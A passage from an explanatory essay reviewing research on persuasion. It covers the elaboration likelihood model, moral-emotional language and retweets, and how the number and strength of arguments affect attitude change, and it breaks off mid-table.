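# Do Short Emotive Messages Persuade More Than Long Nuanced Arguments?

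## The claim and how persuasion is measured

Psychologists define persuasion as a change in someone's attitudes caused by exposure to a message. An attitude is a general evaluation of a person, a thing or an issue, such as liking a candidate or disapproving of a tax. Aristotle divided the means of persuasion into logical argument, the credibility of the speaker and the appeal to emotion. The philosophy paper *Change my view* (2026) contrasts two traditions that grew from his work. According to the first, people who share their evidence and reason well can be expected to converge on the correct view. The second is the study of what actually persuades an audience.

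Many people who write carefully about moral and political questions suspect that a short, heated message would change more minds than their own long and balanced ones. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case on the blog EconLog (2016). He argued that a writer who wants as many converts as possible should appeal to anger, fear and disgust, because everyone feels them. The writer should also tell vivid stories, skip the step-by-step argument, and ignore objections that most of the audience has never heard. Caplan does not recommend this. He would rather have a few readers who reason better, and he accepts that most of the potential audience for careful argument will stop reading before the end.

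Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), on Slate Star Codex, discusses two other writers who reached a similar diagnosis after the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. The journalist Tim Harford had called facts "toothless" and hoped for compelling narratives in their place. Nathan Robinson, writing for the political left, wanted rhetoric and emotional appeal where pure logic had failed. Members of LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning, have long had the same worry. In *Handling Emotional Appeals*, one member admits to habitually shutting such appeals out because their strength is no evidence of their truth. Other contributors praise emotive communication and think that feelings have to be answered with an emotional appeal, such as a story, an epigram or a line of verse.

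Ordinary people seem to share the belief, or at least to act on it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, researchers asked some participants to write a five-star product review that would persuade readers to buy, and others just to describe the product's good features. Those trying to persuade used more emotional language, though their reviews were no more positive, which suggests that they expected emotion to persuade.

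Razib Khan, a blogger on genetics and history, took nearly the opposite view in 2017, arguing that poetry convinces people who already believe and prose convinces those who do not. A sermon takes its main points for granted, so it gives a listener who rejects them no reason to reconsider. Khan cites William F. Buckley and Ta-Nehisi Coates, whose writing delights their own side but strikes many on the other as pretentious or indulgent. A dense, clear argument gives an opponent reasons to think about, though Khan does not expect it to win them over in one sitting. An addendum narrows the claim considerably, to the small part of the population that cares about reasoned argument. Khan thinks most people take their views from what their own group accepts.

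Alexander replies to Harford and Robinson that hardly anyone has tried real debate, meaning one in which two willing people with opposing views and mutual respect discuss one agreed subject without an audience. Where it does happen, it works slowly and only partially. Sarah Stein Lubrano, in the Guardian opinion piece *This article won't change your mind. Here's why* (2025), doubts that words of any kind do much to persuade people. Her example is that after Donald Trump's conviction, fewer Republican voters thought it immoral to falsify a business record. If she is right, choosing between short emotive messages and long nuanced arguments makes little difference.

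### Two texts differ in too many ways

"Long and nuanced" and "short and emotive" each combine several features. Suppose a patient writes two complaints about a drug regulator. One is sixty words in short lines, full of slang and insults. The other is six hundred words in long sentences, with a qualification in every clause. A reader who discards the first may object to the insults, and a reader who gives up on the second may object to the syntax, so the patient can't tell from either reaction what effect length or emotion had on its own.

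Length is the number of words, though longer texts usually also contain more arguments. Nuance means stating opposing reasons, limits and uncertainty alongside one's own case, which a writer can do in two sentences. An emotive message expresses emotion or tries to arouse it in the reader, which are different things, and it can be ten pages long. To separate the effects of length, nuance and emotion, an experimenter would have to write eight versions of one text, covering every combination of long or short, nuanced or one-sided, and emotive or calm, and give each to a different group. Few have done this. Most experiments vary one feature and hold the others constant, so the evidence on each feature comes mostly from separate experiments.

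### Outcomes that people confuse

People who say that a message "works" may have any of six things in mind.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Being noticed | Views, clicks, time spent reading | Some people read in order to disagree |
| Being shared | Reposts and forwards | The recipients may agree already |
| Being rated convincing | A score that readers give the message or its author | Readers tend to favour messages for their own side |
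| Changing an attitude | Stated agreement with the position, compared with a control group | Whether anyone acts on the new opinion |
| Changing behaviour | Votes, donations, purchases | Which part of the message, if any, brought it about |
| Lasting | The same questions, days or months later | How the opinion would stand up to a counter-argument |

An angry post may do very well on the measures in the first two rows and have no effect on the fourth. Sharing data, for instance, measure what people pass on, not what they come to believe. The third row causes more confusion because it closely resembles the fourth. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* reports six experiments with nearly 6,400 participants, who judged expressions of fear or sadness about climate change to be less authentic and less appropriate than neutral comments. Those judgments are about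 the speaker, and a viewer can find a tearful video embarrassing and still come away more worried about the climate. Andrews, one of the researchers, also distinguished between making people care about an issue and changing their minds about it, a distinction the headline blurs.

Attitudes and behaviour come apart too. When Alexander made a case against Trump on Slate Star Codex, one commenter reported that it had shifted some views without altering the "bottom line". A count of changed votes would put that reader down as a failure, and an agreement scale might record a success. (Alexander chose the comments he quoted from among the positive ones, so they illustrate partial change and say little about how common it is.)

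### What an experiment measures

Attitude change is the outcome that experimenters measure most directly. Suppose a city plans to charge cars for entering its centre. A researcher randomly assigns 200 residents to read either a short, angry message in favour of the charge or a text on an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100. The control group, which read the unrelated text, averages 50, and the group that read the message averages 54. Because only chance decided who read what, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the gap of 4 percentage points estimates the message's effect. Every reader may have moved a little, or one in ten may have moved by 40 points, so the gap does not mean that 4% of readers changed sides.

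Other researchers use seven- or nine-point scales, so reviewers convert the results to a common unit to compare studies. They divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 20 points, the standardised effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, usually written *d* = 0.2. Some reviews give a correlation, *r*, and with two groups of equal size a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1. The conversion can mislead, because the same 4-point shift would look twice as large (*d* = 0.4) on an issue where the standard deviation is only 10 points.

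Chance also leaves a margin of error. With 100 people in each group and a spread of 20, the 95% margin is about 5.5 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 9. Comparing two messages takes many more people. If a long, nuanced version moves people by 3 points and the angry one moves them by 4, the researcher would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of a few hundred people that finds "no difference" between two styles therefore doesn't show that they work equally well.

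### Why forum data cannot settle it

Online debates offer far larger samples. On some forums, such as Reddit's ChangeMyView, users mark the replies that changed their view, so researchers can compare those replies with the rest. Ta et al. found in *An inclusive real world investigation of persuasion in language and verbal behavior* that the successful messages were longer, more analytic and less anecdotal. The NZ Herald turned findings like these into advice to write a longer response if you want to change someone's opinion.

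The advice may be sound, but the finding does not establish it. Suppose people who know the subject well write 1,000 replies and people who do not write another 1,000. The knowledgeable writers make 80% of their replies long, and the others make 20% of theirs long. At any length, the knowledgeable writers succeed with 10% of their replies and the others with 2%. In total, 84 of the 1,000 long replies succeed, compared with 36 of the 1,000 short ones. Long replies succeed more than twice as often even though length has no effect in this example, so a novice would not persuade more people by writing longer replies. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as a writer's experience, but they can never measure all of them. Random assignment also deals with the unmeasured differences, but it makes the setting more artificial and usually involves readers who never asked to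 have their minds changed.

### Two routes to a changed mind

By the 1970s psychologists had run many experiments of this kind, and nearly every feature they studied had raised persuasion in some, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain these conflicting results by how hard the audience was thinking. They called this elaboration, the extent to which a person thinks about the arguments and relates them to what they already know.

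Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects the person directly, and among people who enjoy thinking. Distraction, ignorance of the subject or a confusing text can take away the ability. A person who has both follows what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, where the outcome depends on how good the person judges the arguments to be. This thinking can still be biased, because someone with a stake in the answer may think hard but only in one direction. A person who lacks either motivation or ability relies on peripheral cues, which are features of the situation that can shift an attitude without any thought about the arguments, such as the speaker's expertise, a pleasant mood or the number of arguments.

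Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, from the same years, similarly distinguishes systematic reading from the use of learned rules of thumb, such as agreeing with people one likes. Petty and Cacioppo's concept of a cue is broader, because a cue can also persuade by attaching a feeling to a position without a rule.

One of their examples, an imaginary cigarette advertisement, illustrates the theory. It shows a couple riding through majestic mountains, with a list of twenty reasons to prefer the brand below. The reasons serve as arguments for a smoker over fifty who worries about health, provided they deal with health, while the rugged scenery is the argument for a teenage smoker who cares about image. Older non-smokers, who have nothing at stake, may briefly like the brand more because the mountains are beautiful, and teenage non-smokers may do so because twenty reasons sound like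 a lot.

So neither length nor emotion has a fixed effect in this theory. Among people who are barely paying attention, a longer message should persuade *more*, because it looks well supported. Among people who are thinking, extra arguments should help if they are good and hurt if they are poor, a prediction that Petty and Cacioppo tested with messages of three and nine arguments. Emotion should affect inattentive people as a mood that carries over to their view of the position. It should affect attentive people only to the extent that the feeling seems relevant to the question or biases their thoughts. The theory fits poorly with the popular suspicion that inattentive people need brevity, because it predicts that length impresses them, provided they take in the longer message at all. Laboratory studies usually don't test whether they would, which is a question of reach, because participants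 have nothing else to look at.

The theory also predicts that attitudes people have reasoned their way into will last longer, resist counter-argument better and guide behaviour more than attitudes that rest on a cue. Petty and Cacioppo concede that the central route is harder. Persuaders can still succeed with cues, but they have to keep repeating them, as advertisers do.

In an early test, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman played 145 undergraduates a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. Half the students believed that the exam might begin the next year, and the rest that it might begin in ten years, after they had left. Half thought the recording was based on a report by a high-school class, and the rest on one by a national commission under a Princeton professor. Half heard strong arguments and the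 rest weak ones. The researchers deliberately gave every version eight arguments and the same length. Chaiken had earlier compared messages with two and six arguments, and Petty and colleagues pointed out that listeners could have noticed the number of arguments without weighing any of them.

Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, and the others mainly to the supposed expertise of the source. The result supports the model, though few students probably had deep convictions about the topic. The design did not fully separate the two influences, because strong arguments also raised the speaker's rated qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, more than the label of expertise did (5.7 to 6.8).

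### What makes an argument "strong"

Petty and Cacioppo used a pretest to classify arguments as strong or weak. They called a message strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if those thoughts were mostly unfavourable. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the main finding, that strong arguments persuade people who think about them, true by definition. He compared it to reporting that bachelors turn out to be unmarried. If an experiment failed to show the effect, the researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments.

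The objection does not refute the whole model. The 1981 experiment found that the same arguments mattered less to students whom the exam would not affect, a result the definition does not guarantee. But the objection does limit what a writer can learn from the research. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), two judges checked eighteen of the original arguments against an independent set of critical questions, such as whether a claimed effect might have another cause. The strong arguments did better, with 3% of the judges' answers counting against them, compared with 25% for the weak arguments. But the strong arguments also promised more attractive consequences, such as higher starting salaries, while one of the weak arguments promised an increase in students' anxiety. Ordinary participants in an earlier study by Areni and Lutz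 rated the same material and noticed only the difference in attractiveness, not the flaws in the reasoning.

The finding that good arguments persuade attentive readers may thus mean little more than that attentive readers like good news. Under the pretest, a careful essay counts as weak if readers dwell on the difficulties it admits, and an angry paragraph counts as strong if they agree with it.

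## Which messages are seen and shared

A message can only persuade people who see it, and on social media that depends largely on whether other users share it. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) gives the example of a user with 1,000 followers who shares a message. If 10% of those followers each share it with 1,000 followers of their own, it spreads to 100,000 people. A style that people are slightly more willing to share might therefore make up for a weaker effect on each reader.

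People seem more likely to share emotional material. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel review a study of 6,956 news articles in which readers were more likely to email those that aroused awe, anger or anxiety. But most of the evidence on moral and political messages comes from Twitter (now X), where all messages are short, so it can show which words go with more shares but not how a short post compares with a long essay.

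### Counting moral-emotional words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted three kinds of words in each tweet, using an existing list of moral words and another of emotional words. The 329 words that appeared only on the moral list, such as "duty", were classed as purely moral, and the 819 that appeared only on the emotional list, such as "fear", as purely emotional. The 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", were classed as moral-emotional. To check the categories, the researchers showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words from all three, and 76% picked the moral-emotional set as the best combination of morality and emotion.

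A high count of listed words is only a rough sign that a message is emotive. The count misses emotive words that are on neither list, such as "diabolical" in a tweet from the sample that called gay marriage "a diabolical, evil lie". It also ignores how words are used. "Fighting #climatechange is fighting hunger" appears among the examples of moral-emotional tweets, though few people would call it heated.

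The researchers used a regression model to relate the word counts to retweets. For each kind of word, the model gives a rate ratio, the number by which expected retweets are multiplied when a tweet has one more such word. The model held other features constant, including the author's number of followers, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link or a picture. A ratio of 1.00 means no relation, and 1.20 means 20% more expected retweets for each additional word.

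| Topic | Tweets | Purely moral word | Purely emotional word | Moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

The average for moral-emotional words was 1.20, which is where the often-repeated figure of 20% more shares per word comes from. For same-sex marriage, the figure for purely emotional words was almost as high, so the evidence for a special effect of *moral* emotion comes mainly from the other two topics.

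Which emotions went with more retweets depended on the topic. On climate change, only negative moral-emotional words went with more retweets, 31% more for each word. On same-sex marriage, where most of the tweets were celebratory, each positive word went with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. An exploratory analysis of single emotions found that sadness went with fewer retweets on all three topics and that disgust made no significant difference. Anger went with more retweets on climate change but fewer on same-sex marriage. Caplan's recipe of anger, fear and disgust would therefore have been a poor guide even to getting retweets.

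Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed, and counted retweets from the author's own side and the other side separately. For gun control, the boost from moral-emotional words was 20% larger on the author's own side, a difference that was barely statistically significant. For climate change it was 34% larger, and for same-sex marriage there was no clear difference. On gun control and climate change, then, the additional audience came disproportionately through retweets by people who probably already agreed with the author.

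### The replication and how the ratio compounds

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on 849,266 messages. They preregistered it, recording their analysis plan in advance. Hendrix (2021), writing about the preprint in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, said the more recent topics included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings, the death of George Floyd and the dispute over masks. This time the ratio was 1.15.

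The same paper pools 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. The published abstract gives a pooled ratio of 1.13, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.20 (some pages still give the preprint's figure of 1.12). The original estimate of 20% is therefore at the top of this interval, as often happens with the first study of an effect. Brady and colleagues also got a positive result when they used the language model GPT-3.5 to identify the moral-emotional content, so the finding does not depend on the 159 words alone.

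In this model, each additional moral-emotional word multiplies the expected number of retweets by 1.13. A tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get 11.3 with one such word, 12.8 with two, 14.4 with three and 18.4 with five. At the original ratio of 1.20, five words would give 24.9. These figures are averages, and about 70% of the tweets in the 2017 study got no retweets. Five such words is a lot for one tweet, and the calculation assumes that the fifth increases retweets by the same percentage as the first.

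### The letters X, Y and Z

This pattern is called moral contagion, which suggests that the words cause the sharing. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that such data could support a causal claim. They reproduced the 2017 results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Each moral-emotional word went with 28% more sharing in tweets about the Mueller report (on Russian interference in the 2016 American election) and 15% more in tweets about COVID-19. When they adjusted for the same features as the original study, the COVID-19 figure fell to 1%. In #MeToo tweets, each word went with 9% less sharing. The other three collections showed no clear relation, but they were small. For the Women's March, the interval ran from 23% less sharing per word to 38% more, which is compatible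 with both the original finding and its opposite.

Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets because of the letters X, Y and Z. They found this "XYZ contagion" in four of the six collections. In the #MeToo tweets, each additional X, Y or Z was associated with 13% more sharing. The letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six collections, although a fuller model that also counted purely moral and purely emotional words outperformed the letter count in four.

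People don't retweet a message because it contains the letter Y, so the letter must go along with something else that affects sharing. The same might be true of moral-emotional words. Experienced political accounts, for example, might use more of these words and also have followers who retweet everything. Researchers disagree about which differences of this kind to adjust for. They also have to decide how to handle the few tweets that get 100,000 retweets when the typical tweet gets none. In each of the three largest collections, Burton and colleagues ran the analysis with every combination of a set of defensible choices, up to 40 for each theory. Depending on the choices, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing, less sharing or no difference.

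The 2025 paper answers part of this criticism. Burton and colleagues had shown that the pattern did not appear in several new collections, but the pooled estimate, which draws on far more data, shows that it does appear on average. Preregistration also rules out choosing the analysis after seeing the results. However, Burton and colleagues had objected that a preregistered analysis is only one of many defensible ones. Adding more tweets also makes the estimate of a correlation more precise without showing what causes it.

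The effect of emotional language can also vary with how an issue is framed and who posts about it. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when users blamed individuals for an issue. On questions of how institutions govern, the relation weakened and could even reverse. Ordinary users also gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did.

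Better measurement does not remove the problem either. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress, used a language model to identify moral content in the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 papers. Moral content was associated with significantly more retweets in seven of them, including #MeToo. Cheng, Rice and colleagues conclude that word lists had understated the effect, but the figures they compare do not all measure the same thing. Their word-list figure for COVID-19 matches the earlier ratio for moral-emotional words, while their figure for gun control matches the ratio for purely moral words. The seven positive results are of some interest, but the comparison is not good evidence that the effect is larger than word lists had shown.

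### Experiments on sharing, and what sharing does to a reputation

Experiments with random assignment test more directly whether emotive language causes sharing. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, ran five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants. Including moral-emotional expressions in political messages made people more willing to share them, which is good evidence that the language itself has some effect. However, the participants only stated their intention to share, so the size of the effect on real reposts still has to be estimated from correlational studies.

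People who identified strongly with a party, or whose views were more extreme, were more likely to share these messages, even when the researchers controlled for the strength of their attitudes on the issue. Brief reminders of group identity had mixed effects, so willingness to share seems to reflect a lasting attachment to a side more than a momentary reminder of it.

Brady and Van Bavel also found that people saw partisans who shared moral-emotional messages as more committed to their own side but less open-minded, and that members of the other side considered them less worth talking to. This trade-off may suit someone who wants to rally supporters, but a writer who hopes to persuade opponents gains shares while losing goodwill among the people they want to reach. Audiences may also consider a display of emotion inappropriate. These findings don't show that opponents who read the message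 are less persuaded by it, since being willing to talk to someone is different from agreeing with them.

### What a repost records

Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel describe an imaginary partisan, Nancy, who sees a post calling a senator from the other party "the worst", with a vomiting emoji. She learns how people in her network feel about the senator and shares the post. They count this as contagion whether or not Nancy feels disgust herself. She may well have disliked the senator already, in which case the post spread without changing her opinion. Sharing data show that people passed a post on, but not whether it changed their minds. Brady and colleagues made the same point in 2017 and called for tests of how moral-emotional language affects attitudes and behaviour.

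Petitions can be used to compare sharing with signing, which is more demanding. In *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,286,442 posts linking to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. They used a machine-learning program to score how much outrage the posts expressed, and looked up how many signatures each petition had.

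| Language of the posts | Ratio for reposts | Ratio for signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Action and goals | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Group identity ("we", "us") | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Kindness and helping | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Each ratio compares petitions whose posts differ by one standard deviation in that kind of language. More outrage was associated with about 10% more reposts but not with more signatures. More of the other three kinds of language was associated with more signatures but had little relation to reposts.

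Outrage may still help a campaign through reposts. Petitions with more reposts also had more signatures, so Leach and colleagues split the relation between outrage and signatures into two parts. Outrage was associated with about 3% more signatures through the additional reposts, but with about 2% fewer among petitions with the same number of reposts. The two nearly cancel out. One interpretation is that expressing outrage satisfies people and leaves them less inclined to do anything further, but the study cannot test this because it was not preregistered and its data are correlational. Causes that provoke outrage may simply differ from causes that do not, although the results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the petitions' own text. Signatures are also an imperfect measure of persuasion, because many signers would have supported the cause anyway.

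### Headlines and unfinished articles

News sites can run cleaner tests by showing randomly chosen visitors the same article under different headlines and counting the clicks. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, reports that in such tests, adding negative words to a headline raises the share of people who click, whatever the story is about. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) examined the effect of negative words using data from Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. Negative articles also seem to be shared more after publication, judging by the title of a 2024 study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

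This supports the popular suspicion that negative emotion attracts attention, but not the suspicion that short messages attract more of it than long ones. The article stays the same in a headline test, so a long, careful essay can gain readers from a gloomier headline just as a short rant can. Such a headline might also put off some of the essay's intended readers, which a count of clicks would not show.

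A click also doesn't show how much of the article the visitor reads. Caplan's expectation that most people give up on careful argument is plausible, but direct measurements of how many readers finish long political texts are hard to find. The closest figure comes from *Negativity drives online news consumption*, which cites research that most users spend less than five minutes a month on the 25 largest news sites combined. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read fewer than 1,200 words. But this figure describes the general public's use of news sites, and people who choose to open an essay on a subject they care about may be far more patient. Most persuasion experiments can't show how many people would finish a long text by choice, because their readers are a captive audience.

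### Putting reach and reading together

A rough formula connects these findings to persuasion:

total influence = people reached × share who read it through × mean shift per reader

In an invented example, a long, calm post reaches 1,000 people, and 30% of them finish it. A short, angry post contains two moral-emotional words. At the pooled ratio of 1.13 per word, these would raise its retweets by about 28% (1.13 × 1.13 ≈ 1.28), so suppose it reaches 1,280 people and 90% of them finish it. The short post then has 1,152 readers and the long one has 300. If the short post shifts its readers by 1 percentage point on average, the long one must shift its readers by 3.84 points (1,152 ÷ 300) to have the same total influence.

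Most of that disadvantage comes from the finishing rates, which are guesses. They account for a factor of 3, while the additional reach accounts for a factor of 1.28. If 60% of people finished the long post, it would need to move each reader only 1.92 times as far.

The example also overstates the short post's advantage, because 28% more retweets does not usually mean that 28% more people see the post. The author's own followers may see it whether or not anyone retweets it. If 700 of the original 1,000 people were followers and 300 saw it through retweets, the increase would bring the total to 1,084, not 1,280. The formula also omits people who change their minds after reading only half of the long post.

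Who the readers are can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose 80% of the people who see the short, angry post already agree with it, because it spreads mainly on the author's own side, compared with 50% for the long post. An author who wants to convince people who disagree then has about 230 relevant readers with the short post and 150 with the long one. The long post has the same total effect if it moves each of these readers about 1.5 times as far. If the short post pushes some of its 230 further away, its greater reach works against the author.

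## Length and the number of arguments

A long post that loses most of its readers can match a short one only by persuading the remaining readers more. Psychologists have made opposite predictions about whether it will. One is that length helps, either because inattentive readers take it as a sign of a strong case or because attentive readers get more reasons to agree. The other is that length hurts, because a writer who keeps adding arguments soon runs out of good ones, and the weak arguments make the strong ones less persuasive. Researchers call this effect dilution.

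A message can be longer because it contains more arguments or because each argument is longer. Word counts from debate forums don't distinguish between the two, and most experimenters have varied only the number of arguments.

### Three arguments or nine

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo reused the topic of their earlier experiment, a compulsory final examination. Students read either three or nine arguments for the exam, all strong or all weak. One strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. One weak argument was that requiring graduate students but not undergraduates to take such exams was like racial discrimination. As before, only some of the students expected to have to take the exam.

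Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three. According to the summary in *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), they even found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three strong ones. Students who expected to sit the exam agreed more after the three strong arguments. So the first group seems to have judged by the number of arguments and the second by their content.

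Comparing three strong arguments with nine weak ones can't show that adding weak arguments to strong ones reduces persuasion, because the two sets differ in both number and quality. In a pilot study, however, Petty and Cacioppo found that three strong arguments persuaded people more than the same three with three weak ones added. Weaver and colleagues suggest that very poor arguments may reduce persuasion by discrediting the writer. Someone who reads the comparison with racial discrimination may decide that the writer is ill-informed and stop trusting the claim about the accrediting board too.

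Four years earlier, Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had found a different pattern. Students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. The administrator first praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the praise or insults made no difference to them. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by the praise or insults but not by the number of arguments.

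Both experiments suggest that involved readers use the additional arguments as reasons. The results differ for uninvolved readers, who were swayed by the number of arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment but not in Chaiken's. This may be because Chaiken's students had an easier cue, since noticing an insult takes less effort than counting arguments. The difference in the number of arguments was also larger in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment (three versus nine) than in Chaiken's (two versus six).

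A third experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987), found no significant effect of the number of arguments, alone or in combination with involvement. Students again read three or nine arguments, and the researchers made some of them feel involved by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. The arguments were of moderate quality, so involved readers had no particular reason to be won over or put off by more of them, but that doesn't explain why the number didn't affect uninvolved readers either. The researchers suggest that any mention of a final exam made all the students read diligently.

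Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, pooled earlier studies on the effect of supporting information in a message. The more involved people were, the more this information changed their attitudes. This agrees with Chaiken's result and is encouraging for writers of long pieces, whose readers have usually chosen the subject. Stiff also criticised the assumption that people either weigh the content or rely on cues, and saw no reason why an involved reader could not do both.

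### The same arguments in more words

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, varied the number of words in a message but kept the number of arguments at three. They gave 120 students two minutes to list what they knew about preserving the environment and two more to list what they had done about it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who opposed preservation. Each argument took about 160 words in the long version and 70 to 85 in the short version. The two versions made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest had rated them as similarly strong.

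Before reading the arguments against preservation, the students firmly supported it, averaging 2.2 on a 15-point scale where higher numbers meant less support. The table shows their average opinions afterwards, combining the groups that read strong arguments with those that read weak ones.

| Facts and actions the student had listed | After the long version | After the short version |
|---|---|---|
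| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Doubling the number of words moved the least knowledgeable students by another 1.5 points (about 11 points on a 0–100 scale) and made almost no difference to the rest. Wood and colleagues conclude that people who can't easily judge the arguments instead assume that a longer message is stronger. The most knowledgeable students changed their minds least overall and were the only group persuaded significantly more by strong arguments than by weak ones.

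This is the best evidence that wordiness alone can persuade, but it is not very strong. Only 8 to 14 students at each level of knowledge read each version. Length had a significant effect among the least knowledgeable students, but its effect did not differ significantly between the three groups. The long versions also contained more detail, which may itself have persuaded some readers. Stiff's review offers little support for the explanation either, since knowledge did not change the effect of supporting information in the studies it pooled.

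### Adding and averaging

Dilution is puzzling at first, because a weak argument for a policy still supports it. Whether adding one can make a message less persuasive depends on how readers combine the arguments they read. Psychologists have proposed two rules for how readers do this, both from research on how people form impressions of each other.

Suppose that *s*₀ is the reader's attitude before reading, that *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the strengths of the arguments, and that each *w* is the weight the reader gives to that item. The adding rule is:

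attitude = *s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The weighted-average rule is:

attitude = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Under the adding rule, any argument with a strength above zero makes the attitude more favorable, so a writer should include every argument that has some merit. Under the averaging rule, each new argument also reduces the others' share of the total weight.

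Suppose a reader's attitude is an average that gives their initial attitude and each argument equal weight. If the reader starts at 0 (neutral), one argument of strength 8 produces an attitude of (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4. Adding three arguments of strength 6 raises it to (0 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 6) ÷ 5 = 5.2. Adding three arguments of strength 2 instead lowers it to (0 + 8 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.8.

An additional argument helps if it is stronger than 4, the attitude this reader already holds, even if it is weaker than the best argument. Under the same rule, longer messages also persuade more when quality stays constant. Four arguments of strength 8 produce an attitude of 6.4, compared with 4 for one, because together they outweigh the reader's initial indifference.

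A reader who starts out opposed has a lower threshold. If the reader starts at −4, the strong argument raises the attitude to 2, and three more arguments of strength 2 leave it there. In principle, weak arguments should therefore reduce persuasion less among opponents than among neutral readers. But opponents rarely score arguments as neutral readers do. If this reader takes the same three arguments as reasons to disagree and scores each at −2, the attitude falls from 2 to −0.4.

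### When extra arguments help and when they hurt

In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) ran four experiments in which people read one strong argument with or without several weaker ones. Readers then rated the proposal on five scales from 1 to 5, such as "not useful" to "useful".

In Study 1a, a fictitious local politician wrote a Facebook post in favour of renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would save energy and reduce air pollution. The three weak arguments were that the hall would get another window, the foyer softer lighting and the terrace new tiles. Adding the weak arguments increased support, from 3.88 among people who saw only the strong argument to 4.22 among those who saw all four.

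Study 1b repeated the test with a railway line. The strong argument was that passengers would save 30 minutes, and the weak ones were that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. This time support fell from 3.75 with the strong argument alone to 3.47 with all four.

Obermaier and Koch think the results differ because the "weak" arguments in Study 1a were not weak enough. On a 5-point scale of strength, readers in that study gave the strong argument for the cultural centre 3.92 and the weak ones 3.14 on average, a gap of 0.78. For the railway, the figures were 4.13 and 2.82, a gap of 1.31. Obermaier and Koch proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and another passage in the paper gives different ratings for Study 1a, 4.22 and 3.21, a gap of 1.01. Both figures for the Study 1a gap are still smaller than the gap for the railway.

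Studies 2 and 3 tested the explanation with arguments that students had rated beforehand. In Study 2, people read a news article about renovating a swimming pool. The strong argument was again a cleaner heating system. Adding four weak ones, such as installing two more changing cubicles and removing scratches from the shower tiles, reduced support from 4.32 to 4.04.

In Study 3, a private hospital group advertised an annual health check to young adults. The strong argument was that the check could detect heart disease early. Some participants also read three moderate arguments, such as the check's assessment of emotional stress. Others also read three very weak ones, including a free video about cholesterol and a break from their daily routine. The moderate arguments raised support from 3.56 to 4.07, and the very weak ones lowered it to 3.11.

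| Study | Average strength of the extra arguments (1–5) | Strong argument alone | With the extra arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
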